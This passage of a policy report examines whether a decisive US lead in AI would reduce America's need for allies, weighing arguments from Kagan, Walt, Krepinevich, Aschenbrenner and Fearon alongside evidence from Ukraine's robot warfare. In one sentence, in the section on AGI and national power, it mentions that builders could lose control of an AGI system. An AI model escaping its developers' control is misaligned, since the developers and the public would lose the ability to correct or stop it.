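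Kagan gives no figure for the extra cost. If the United States had to replace a quarter of what Canada and the European members of NATO spend on defence, it would need $152 billion a year, based on the 2025 estimate of $608 billion. That is roughly half a percent of American GDP, which it could afford today without help from AI. The worrying part of Kagan's forecast is therefore the risk of war, because Americans would have to fight, or threaten to fight, for things they now get by asking.

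That risk exists only if there are rivals to fight. Kagan describes a world in which several great powers, including a rearmed Germany and Japan, compete for bases and sea routes. If the United States had a decisive AI lead, no other country could win such a contest, and most would not start one. His forecast of higher spending depends more on a strong China than any other part of the case does.

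Schake's list holds up better, because several of its items do not depend on rivals. Transport aircraft need somewhere to land whether or not China is strong. The importance of these items depends on how much they would cost to replace, which varies. A force with fewer soldiers in danger would need fewer hospitals like Landstuhl, but it would still need fuel, spare parts and a place to unload them. Faster growth from AI would probably make American debt safer, and so lower the government's borrowing costs, whatever other governments thought of the president.

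Sanctions are harder to judge. A decisive lead might give Washington a new way to enforce them, since it could refuse its best AI to anyone who traded with the target. But Schake explains that threatening to exclude a country from the American market gives it no reason to cooperate if Washington is going to restrict its access anyway. Likewise, threatening to withhold AI would work only if countries that cooperated could count on keeping their access, so Washington would still have to be a reliable supplier, though not necessarily a military protector.

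The United States' need for allies also depends partly on what it wants to do abroad. If it stopped fighting in the Middle East, it would not need Belgian ports to get there. Kagan accepts that a real retreat into the Western Hemisphere would at least be consistent, but he points out that within a year Trump had struck Iran and Syria, seized Venezuela's president and threatened to take Greenland. A decisive lead in AI could encourage such ambitions by making each operation look easier, and the United States would use more ports and airfields if it acted in more places.

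In *Fighting Without Friends*, Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects strained alliances, depleted munitions and an unsustainable defence budget to force hard choices on the Pentagon. She recommends flexible and innovative weapons to deter China and Russia, which is close to what people who think AI can substitute for allies want. She also recommends repairing relations with allies, because she thinks those relations make American military strength credible. AI could make the weapons much cheaper without improving those relations.

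### Where discarded allies could go

In 2009, Stephen Walt argued that the strongest state in a one-superpower world depends less on allies. He now argues that the United States cannot behave as if it still lived in that world. In *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), he describes a dominant state that tries to come out ahead in every dealing with friends and enemies, and uses its protection to extract money and concessions. Weaker states tolerate this, he writes, if they depend heavily on the dominant state's market or if some other country threatens them more.

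He thinks the strategy defeats itself. A threat to withdraw protection stops working if Washington never carries it out, and once Washington does, it has nothing left to threaten. Meanwhile other governments reduce their dependence on the United States. Shortly after American tariffs on Indian goods rose to 50% in August 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, went to China for a summit with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Vietnam expanded its military ties with Russia. Canada set out to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, and the EU signed trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur.

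These examples are weaker evidence about alliances than they look. India and Vietnam, which made the sharpest political moves, are not treaty allies of the United States. The allies mostly signed trade agreements. Japan and South Korea held their first joint trade talks with China in five years, but they also promised large investments in the United States in exchange for lower American tariffs, and neither asked American troops to leave. A country can prepare for a break with the United States by diversifying its trade, and do so for decades without ending the alliance.

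Kagan and Schake both expect discarded allies to do worse than make trade deals, but they disagree about what. Kagan expects them to rearm, some with nuclear weapons. Germany, Britain, France and Poland together could then deter Russia and make an American president hesitate before bullying them. He stresses that this would not be burden-sharing, because the rearmed countries would follow their own interests and owe Washington nothing. Schake thinks the Europeans are already strong enough to beat Russia in a conventional war but lack the confidence to try, so she expects them to make concessions. After Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine, France and Germany pressed Kyiv into the Minsk agreements, which left Russian forces in place, and Russia invaded again in 2022. The United States would lose either way, because its former allies would become rivals or accommodate the rivals it already has.

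Allies could also pool their strength. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers "to build our strength at home and to act together". Santoro (2026) treats the speech as a landmark in *The Strategic Awakening of Middle Powers*. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, replied in July that such countries have no coherent basis for aligning. He argued that India, Japan and Australia still rely on Washington for their security, Singh (2026) reports in *Why Is The US Dismissing A 'Middle Powers' Alliance?*.

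The German Marshall Fund then published short responses from five of its contributors in *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, and they were also divided. Özgür Ünlühisarcıklı agrees with Colby on the facts and sees countries with overlapping interests rather than a movement, most of which would prefer to work with the United States. Carrie Lee thinks European governments are already acting to reduce American leverage over their military decisions, mainly by buying from their own defence firms. Martin Quencez finds that the middle-power idea appeals to European parties from left to right. He concedes Colby's main point, that Europe cannot do without American technology and defence, but adds that no politician wins votes by telling people there is no alternative.

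Events so far favour those who doubt that middle powers will act collectively. When the Gulf crisis began in 2026, Germany, France and Britain issued one statement and Canada another, but the middle powers issued none as a group, according to Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026). Cooperation came more easily on particular industries. Canada's AI strategy names the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan and several European states as partners. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, argues from history that middle powers lack the shared ideology that a lasting coalition needs. Walt himself does not expect the United States to face a "vast countervailing coalition".

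The Quincy Institute's *European Hedging as a Diplomatic Opportunity for the United States* offers another reply, that Washington need not mind European hedging. The institute favours a less military American foreign policy, and it argues that this would be easier to pursue if Europeans depended less on the United States and had better relations with other major powers. If protecting Europe is mostly a cost, the United States saves money when Europe protects itself. This works only if Europeans do protect themselves. If they behave as Schake expects, the United States saves money on troops, but Russia gains influence.

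All of these routes look worse if the United States has a decisive AI lead. Walt says the strategy must fail because China is an economic and military peer, so other countries have another power to turn to. If China were no longer a peer, the situation would resemble the one in his 2009 theory, where a weak state has no other superpower to approach. Rearmament would still help Poland against Russia, but a United States that its strongest rival could not resist would not fear a rearmed Poland. Nuclear proliferation could still trouble it, since each new nuclear state might use its weapons by mistake or in panic.

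Allies may have fewer alternatives to the United States in AI than in any other field. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, concludes that European allies must be able to use military AI, above all advanced models, without the United States, and that they still have to build an industry to supply it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, though together they could keep some freedom to choose between the two. That freedom would shrink if Chinese systems fell far behind, because allies would have to choose between the American system and a much worse one. Pooling money would then help only if the group could build a system close to the frontier.

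The argument from allies' reactions is therefore strongest before the American lead becomes decisive. An ally that expects Washington to discard it later has good reason to look for other partners now, while China is still a serious alternative and American companies still need European machines. If enough allies relaxed their controls on exports to China, for instance, the American lead would grow more slowly and might never become decisive.

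## The case that allies would be wanted for different things

Both cases so far treat the need for allies as a single quantity that an AI lead would either shrink or leave much the same. A third view is that the lead would change what Washington wants from allies. Some contributions would stop mattering and others would matter more, so an ally would become more or less important depending on what it owns.

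The fullest early version of this view is about precision weapons, satellites and sensors, not AI. Krepinevich, who directed the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank in Washington, set it out in 2000, when American military superiority was near its height. He still expected the United States to rely on its allies more over the following decades, but for "substantially different kinds of military capability and basing support".

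He had three reasons. Regional powers such as China and India would grow, and each could concentrate its forces near home while the United States spread its own around the world. Missiles and commercial satellite images would let even second-rank armies hit the large fixed bases that American forces used. And new threats to American territory would draw money away from operations abroad.

All three are reasons to expect the American lead to narrow, so his forecast of growing reliance does not apply to a decisive AI lead. His list of what a dominant power wants from its allies is more useful, because it can be checked against any new technology.

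### What earlier dominant powers took

Krepinevich compared the United States with four earlier powers. Athens collected money from its allies and spent it on a fleet that came to dominate them. After a plague and a failed expedition to Sicily, many of those allies deserted, and Athens lost its war with Sparta. Rome took soldiers from its Italian allies, who supplied more than half of its army. When Hannibal invaded to break up this alliance, more than half of the allies stayed loyal and Rome won.

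Napoleon mostly fought against coalitions, and later turned to allies to replace his casualties and help control his empire. These allies were states he had beaten, and they changed sides soon after his invasion of Russia failed. Nineteenth-century Britain kept a strong navy and a small army, and relied on continental allies for most of the troops in a major war. It joined and left coalitions as the threat changed.

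Krepinevich thought the American position was most like Britain's and recommended a similarly pragmatic approach. When Germany's fleet grew before the First World War, Britain relied on Japan in East Asia and France in the Mediterranean, and brought its own ships home to the North Sea. He imagined the United States concentrating its forces abroad instead, in Asia, while Europeans guarded the Atlantic and Mediterranean.

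The comparison shows that very strong states have still wanted allies. But Athens wanted money and the other three mainly wanted soldiers, and those are among the things AI is most likely to make plentiful. Britain is a partial exception, because it also needed its continental allies to stop any one power from dominating Europe. Better machines would have removed that need only if they had made Britain strong enough to do this alone.

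### Work that machines could do

Krepinevich lists eight things a dominant power wants from its allies. It wants them to be reliable, give it access to places, add to its forces, share technology, pay their share, leave it free to act alone, lend its wars legitimacy and avoid dragging it into trouble.

Some of what allies provide is labour in a broad sense, meaning soldiers, analysts and engineers, or the money to hire them. Good enough machines could replace it. Other contributions are tied to a particular country, such as a harbour, a mineral deposit, or South Korea's vote, which only its government can cast.

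The forces that allies add mostly provide manpower. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, American aircraft flew about two-thirds of the missions, and each allied strike aircraft needed on average three American planes to support it. The United States then provided only 7,000 of the 50,000 peacekeepers for Kosovo. Krepinevich wanted to extend this division of labour. American forces would keep the satellites, command networks and long-range strikes, while allies would keep the peace, control cities and supply most of the ground troops in regional wars.

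Machines will probably be able to fly bombers and sort satellite images before they can patrol a hostile city. For some years, then, an AI lead might make allied infantry more useful relative to allied pilots. Once machines could patrol too, allied soldiers would contribute little beyond knowledge of their own country.

Technology is also largely the product of labour. Britain gave the United States important work on nuclear weapons and jet engines during the Second World War. By 1996 Germany, Britain and France together spent less than a third as much on military research as the United States did, so the United States had less to gain from their work. AI that can do research would reduce that gain further, although a machine that only one foreign company can make would stay valuable to the United States until an American company learned to make it.

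Krepinevich had a more original idea about what the United States should give in return. He proposed lending allies advanced equipment instead of selling it, so that the United States would not have armed a rival if an ally later changed sides. Allies would connect to American satellites and command networks when they needed them, without owning them. Companies already sell AI in much this way, by running the model on their own computers and answering customers' requests. He also saw a drawback, which applies to AI as well. If Washington refused help at a critical moment, as it did when it opposed the British and French invasion of Egypt in 1956, the alliance might never recover.

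Money is the allied contribution the United States could most easily do without. Allies covered about $54 billion of the $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States, and nearly all of that came from rich countries with weak armies. If AI made the United States much richer, it would have little need for such payments, though it might still demand them.

### Things only the ally can give

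Geography is fixed, but the military value of a place depends on the weapons in use. Krepinevich expected large bases within reach of enemy missiles to lose value. He expected big countries further back to become more valuable, because American aircraft could scatter among many small airfields there. His candidates were Australia, Turkey and, with heavy reservations, Russia. Russia now looks like a poor choice, which is a reason to distrust any ranking of allies twenty years ahead.

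He also considered arrangements that needed no host country, such as long-range forces in the United States and floating bases about a mile long. If AI made these cheap, some locations would stop mattering. But he warned that bringing forces home could make American promises less credible.

An ally gives the United States freedom of action by not getting in its way. In 1999 American aircraft attacked Yugoslavia from Italian bases, while Greece, also a NATO member, refused them the use of its bases. Krepinevich's remedy was "layering", in which allies add more of what American forces already have. An ally that withholds 20 of 100 minesweepers slows the operation, but one that owns all of them can veto it. He had the same worry about foreign-made parts and software in American weapons, and suggested stockpiles and second suppliers. AI cannot replace an ally's permission where it is needed,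 but it could make it much easier to duplicate whatever a single ally provides, so Washington would have to ask for permission less often.

Legitimacy comes from other governments' votes and participation, so AI cannot produce it, but Washington might want it less. Krepinevich noticed that the larger the American operation, the more important the allies that joined it. The United States seemed comfortable acting alone only in brief punitive strikes, such as the 1998 attack on sites linked to Osama bin Laden. Autonomous weapons could make many more operations resemble those strikes, with few American casualties and no long occupation. The 2026 war against Iran, fought despite European reluctance, suggests that Washington already wanted allied participation less than Krepinevich thought.

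He called the last item on the list the "Austria-Hungary syndrome". Before 1914 Germany gained little military strength from its alliance with Austria-Hungary and took on its quarrels, above all with Russia. Restraint has to come from the ally itself. A decisive lead would make a war started by a reckless ally less dangerous for the United States, but the ally might take more risks, knowing that its protector could not lose.

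Reliability differs from the other seven items, which are services, because it affects how much they are worth. An unreliable ally is only a nuisance where machines can do its work, but reliability matters as much as ever where Washington has no substitute for the ally's harbour or mine.

The list omits denial, the benefit of keeping an ally out of a rival's hands, but Krepinevich raised it later. His example was France and Russia, which both lacked a major ally until they joined forces in the 1890s and Germany faced a possible war on two fronts. An ally's refusal to serve a rival is fixed, like a vote.

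Washington already values that refusal highly in its AI policy. In August 2026 it was preparing a letter telling partner countries to choose between the United States and China on AI, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). One reason was Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves and had joined both Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, and China's rival AI organisation, according to China Money Network's *United States Urges Countries to Choose Sides in Global AI Race* (2026).

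Because of AI, America also wants new things from its allies, mainly land, electricity, water and minerals. The Philippines has agreed to develop an industrial hub for Pax Silica about two hours from Manila, covering roughly 3,000 football fields. The government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the hub, and that opponents say it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The Philippine government may therefore face the sort of domestic opposition that foreign bases have often provoked, although the site is for factories and computers.

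### Who would be kept

If Washington wants particular things from its allies, it will value some more than others. Beckley's 2020 essay, which forecast that automation would make the United States more self-reliant, divided the allies into groups, with Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom remaining regular partners. These four are well spread around the world, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies already work closely with their American counterparts. All except Japan also had growing working-age populations, so they could afford to contribute.

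A second group, including the Baltic states, Taiwan and the Gulf monarchies, would be buffers close to American adversaries. Washington would arm them but no longer plan to defend them. Everything else, including NATO and the alliance with South Korea, would be negotiable, and countries with little to offer would have to find new partners or look after themselves.

The buffers are on the list only for their location, which AI does not change. But the population test is hard to reconcile with Beckley's own argument. If machines can do the work of people, a growing workforce should count for less, and Canada's or Australia's place among the favoured four would depend on geography and shared intelligence. In 2000, Krepinevich had put Canada, Britain and Australia at the top because of common interests, stable government and cultural ties. He put Japan two groups lower, with South Korea, Taiwan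 and Turkey.

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that by July 2026 the White House was judging partners by how they could help it win the AI race, and that shared values and security interests were no longer enough. It described Europe as at once a restraint on American policy, an indispensable partner and a competitor. The EU had just joined Pax Silica, even though Washington was restricting European access to the most advanced American models. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

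Ranking countries by how useful they are in the AI race gives a different order from Beckley's. South Korea, which he thought negotiable, makes advanced chips and signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in December 2025. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom also signed it, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon afterwards, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Canada, one of Beckley's four regular partners, was not among these countries.

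In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco, promising to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure such as ports and energy systems. Four of the nine (Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) have defence treaties with the United States, but India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates do not. A country may therefore be useful enough to American AI to gain a place in the supply chain without gaining a promise of defence, whereas Estonia has such a promise but far less to offer the AI industry.

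The United States also still wants bases and defence spending from its allies, as both weighed against deep troop cuts in Europe in 2026. For now the administration seems to be ranking allies in two ways at once, and some do much better on one ranking than on the other.

### Different, or just smaller

America's need for an ally can change and shrink at the same time. Suppose, in invented units, that an ally's troops and analysts are worth 8 to Washington and its port is worth 4. AI then cuts the value of the troops and analysts to 1 but raises the value of the port to 6, because long-range drones need somewhere to refuel. The port is now by far the ally's most valuable contribution, but the ally's total value has fallen from 12 to 7.

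People who say that allies would be wanted for different things often consider only the port. Krepinevich could predict both a new division of labour and a greater need for allies because he expected strong rivals. Without strong rivals, the port's value might not rise to 6.

New agreements do little to show what the United States needs from its allies, because a government can sign a declaration without giving up much. What the United States gives in return is not a very good guide either, because an ally with no other possible protector may get little for something the United States badly wants.

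Washington's response to an ally's refusal would be more revealing. If protests led Manila to cancel the hub and the United States made a better offer, the Philippine site would be hard to replace. If the project moved to Vietnam instead, Washington would still need foreign land, but not specifically in the Philippines. If American companies built it in Nevada with robots, the need for foreign sites would have shrunk.

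Another test is whether Washington keeps demanding that partners stay out of China's AI organisation. The demand makes sense while China is close enough in AI to benefit from what those partners supply. If a growing lead reduces America's need for allies, Washington should lose interest in such demands as its lead grows. If it still offered protection or technology to keep Kazakhstan's minerals from China when China could no longer do much with them, denying China supplies would be a more lasting reason for alliances than one would expect under a decisive lead.

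## Would an AI lead remove the threats that allies help contain?

An ally loses value to the United States if something else can do its work or if the work no longer needs doing. Even a harbour that no machine could replace would lose most of its military purpose if China could no longer threaten anyone near it.

Beckley once expected ageing to weaken China and Russia, but both rearmed anyway. An AI lead would have to weaken them in some other way, and their nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle. A country that can destroy American cities can still frighten America's allies, even if its army and economy have fallen far behind.

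### The argument that rivals could not resist

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and much-cited case for an overwhelming lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, such as guided bombs and tank sights that worked at night.

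He thinks superintelligence could open a similar gap quickly, because billions of automated scientists might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, each year of lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a country two or three years ahead would have a lead like the coalition's over Iraq.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects a large AI lead to defeat nuclear weapons too. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough.

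In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out what would have to be true for an AI lead to remove the threats that allies help contain. They grant these conditions for the sake of argument, to show that a race would then be extremely dangerous. The jump in military capability has to be sudden, because if it were gradual, other states would keep up by building their own systems, or would interfere before the leader finished. The leader must also be able to take away a nuclear rival's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

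The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) describes how AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90% by the mid-2030s. A country with a lead in AI could then afford enough equipment to attack all of a rival's nuclear forces, while the rival struggled to build countermeasures in time. This is more plausible than mouse-sized drones because it needs only cheap production. Nuclear forces are also slow to replace. A missile submarine is meant to serve for about forty years, during which the technology for finding it could improve a great deal.

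### What a nuclear rival could still do

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that no lead in AI is likely to give a country either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. His chapter appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned.

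A disarming strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could estimate the odds of success. The defender can make the problem harder with decoys and random movements, which don't require frontier AI.

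Missile defence has a similar problem. Aschenbrenner cites Israel, which reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 Iranian missiles with American and allied help. The same success rate against 300 nuclear missiles would let three through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 300, a defence could miss only about one missile in 2,800, assuming its failures were independent.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that a worried state could smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Such a state could also keep its missile submarines in lakes such as Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies.

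All of this takes time to arrange, and the main disagreement is about how much time a rival would have. If the jump took months, Aschenbrenner might be right about forces in their present state. But Russia and China already know that Americans are discussing such a jump, and hiding a few weapons is much easier than finding all of them. The attacker also needs to be nearly certain of success, so the defender only has to keep that in doubt. Fearon has the better argument on the evidence so far, though nobody can test it.

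His view has consequences for allies that he does not state. He writes that the stronger side usually won major wars before nuclear weapons, but that war between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but American superiority has not forced it to give up its nuclear weapons. If Russia threatened a Baltic state, the outcome would depend heavily on which side seemed to care more. American soldiers living in the threatened country are much stronger evidence that Washington cares than a large fleet of drones, so their bases would still have a purpose even if machines did all the fighting.

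### Winning a war and getting one's way

Even a country that could win easily might not get what it wanted. Weisiger, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, 2025), points out that the United States had enough military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose its preferred governments there. He also doubts that superior intelligence makes victory safe. Germany's 1940 attack through the Ardennes succeeded, but French and British generals could have cut the attackers off if they had understood the plan sooner. A brilliant AI might find the best gamble available, but the plan could still fail. In Ukraine, each side has answered new drones with jamming and nets, and both constantly have to replace their losses. An army with the best AI would still depend on how fast its factories could resupply it.

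The point about Afghanistan is weaker here because containment requires less than conquest. But stopping an army once does not remove the threat for good. After the Gulf War, the lopsided victory that Aschenbrenner uses as his model, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, and the United States contained him with air patrols flown from bases in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Turkey.

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, might translate into national power. A country that built AGI would still have to find valuable uses for it that cost less than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that some uses would not work out. AGI could also reduce a country's power, for instance if its builders lost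 control of the system or if it disrupted domestic politics.

RAND researchers question how long a lead would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that reinforce themselves from those that bring only temporary gains. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn against an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They recommend instead making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. That advice makes sense only if rivals will probably have such weapons, in which case there would still be threats for allies to help contain.

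Theft could also shorten a lead. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first, and China could do the same to the United States. Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China would be able to steal their key methods or the models themselves.

### The lead in late 2026

On most public tests, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, judged in the spring that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so they are a reasonable stand-in for China. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that Britain's AI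 Security Institute had found open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

The gap looks wider on the most dangerous tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the riskiest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

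The measured gap can also change within weeks. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on 23 October that Moonshot's new model scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index, when the leading American models scored between 53 and 58. By 4 December, after new American releases, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The October score came from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which used version 4.3.2 of the index. If the December comparison used a later version, the change in the gap is only approximate. These tests cover only released models, and companies on both sides may have better ones.

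The American lead is much larger in computing capacity. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 and China had 15%. In November 2026 Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The largest American site was already about that size in August 2024, and Epoch AI found that the record size had since doubled every seven months. If that pace has continued, the largest site is now about 14 times the size of Horinger.

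China will not close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia's chips about 100 times the total computing power of Huawei's, compared with roughly 200 times in 2026. American chip exports could narrow the gap much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

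The United States leads by months in AI models and by years in computing capacity, and neither lead is decisive. The computing lead may come to matter more. A country that copies a model but has a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies, which is a serious handicap if those copies are doing the work of scientists and engineers.

### What allies would still have to contain

An AI lead of months would remove none of the threats that allies help contain, so Washington would need its allies about as much as it does now. Those allies include the Netherlands and Japan, whose export controls help preserve the American lead in computing.

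Russia gives a rough idea of what a lead of years would change. No Russian company is near the frontier of AI, so the United States has probably been years ahead of Russia for some time, yet Russia is still the main threat that NATO plans against. This is only a partial test, because the United States has only begun to turn its lead into weapons. Once it has done so, invading a neighbour should become harder, since Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting will help defenders more than attackers. The United States could then defend Poland with fewer American or allied troops. But Russia would still have nuclear missiles, and allied bases and political support would still help the United States deter it.

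A growing lead could even increase the need for allies for a time, because a rival that feared losing for good might strike first, as AI Scenarios warned. Katzke and Futerman think such an attack could be limited. China might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, betting that Washington would not respond with all-out nuclear war. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND writes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. So even if Fearon is right about nuclear retaliation, China might still attack because its leaders believed Aschenbrenner.

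Mueller also gives reasons why China might hold back. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system that a private company had built. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr wants both governments to lower the risk through restraint and mutual assurance instead of threatening to attack each other's AI projects.

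If reassurance failed, the United States would need some allies badly. Taiwan's chip factories are within easy range of Chinese missiles. Radars in Japan could give early warning of a launch. Mueller suggests making the AI industry harder to cripple by keeping spare capacity in several places, including allied countries. A country that hosted this capacity might become a target in a war over American AI, which is entrapment in Snyder's sense, and it could reasonably demand a lot in return for the risk. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor visible from outside, so this period could last for years and end without anyone knowing.

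A decisive lead, if one is possible, would end the need for containment. If Aschenbrenner is right, Russia and China could no longer threaten anyone, and the garrisons meant to deter them would be unnecessary. Some dangers would remain, though. Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons, and stopping them depends more on cooperation between police forces and health agencies than on military bases. If Fearon is right about retaliation, no lead over a nuclear power can be fully decisive, and the need for allies would shrink but not disappear.

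Even if AI gave the United States the ability to destroy Russia's nuclear forces in a first strike, Washington might not know it. It could not test such a strike without starting a nuclear war, so it might go on acting as if Russia could retaliate. It would then have reason to keep the allies that help it deter Russia.

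## Could autonomous forces and AI analysts replace allied troops, bases and intelligence?

Unless its AI lead disarmed Russia and China, the United States would still have to deter them. To replace allies in that work, machines would have to fight where allied soldiers would fight, hit targets that American aircraft now reach from allied bases, and gather the intelligence that allied services now gather.

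South Korea, for example, keeps about 450,000 people on active duty, roughly as many as the whole active US Army. The 23,400 Americans serving there are outnumbered by South Korean troops about nineteen to one. Washington would not have to replace all of those South Koreans, because they would defend their own country with or without an alliance. But to hold the peninsula without relying on them, it would need an army's worth of machines, and the number required would depend on how many soldiers each machine could replace.

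### Soldiers and robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has a strong reason to test whether machines can replace troops, because its ground combat brigades are short of about 100,000 trained infantry, according to Trench Art. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack in which a Ukrainian brigade sent dozens of machines and no people against Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi. Armed ground robots and drones, which soldiers steered from a distance, overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced what he called the war's first capture of an enemy position by robots and drones alone, and said the Russians there had surrendered. The Lyptsi attack had come more than a year earlier, and experts told The Moscow Times that the announcement was mainly publicity (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With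 Drones and Robots*, 2026).

Such assaults are rare. Ground robots mostly carry ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 14,000 of these missions in May 2026, up from about 7,500 in January, as UNITED24 Media reports in *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026). Some 230 units were using the robots by then, averaging about two missions a day each. The Ukrainian commander Andriy Biletskyi thinks units that use them well could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80% fewer eventually, according to the Lowy Institute. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days.

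The analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman found as few as six Ukrainian infantry per kilometre in some sectors of the front, where a battalion of several hundred would normally stand. But Ukraine's armed forces still have roughly a million people for a front of about 700 miles, or nearly 900 per kilometre. Many of those who left the trenches now fly drones. A small attack drone that a pilot steers by its camera needs a trained team of three or four, and in some sectors drone crews are dying in higher numbers than the infantry, The American Prospect reports.

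In Ukraine, robots have reduced the number of people in the most exposed places much more than they have reduced the size of the army. Those places also have fewer people partly because Ukraine is short of soldiers. The Atlantic Council points out in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, Ukrainian soldiers still have to clear and hold it.

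Better AI could reduce the number of soldiers an army needs in two ways. If it steered drones well enough for one person to supervise ten, those ten would need one soldier instead of 30 or 40. It could also let robots search buildings and tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, which is much harder. Autonomous steering looks close to solved, since both sides already field some fully autonomous drones. An army with only that ability would need far fewer drone crews but about as many infantry to clear towns.

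### What the Pentagon has bought

Severini describes a version of "America First" foreign policy in which American soldiers come home from abroad and uncrewed weapons make up for their absence. The Pentagon's purchases are still far too small for that. In 2026 it delivered more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East, at a cost of about $782 million. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Only about 1,300 were attack drones, and just over 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines. FlightGlobal reports that a single Russian factory makes as many as 5,500 long-range attack drones a month, a rate at which it would produce 1,300 in about a week.

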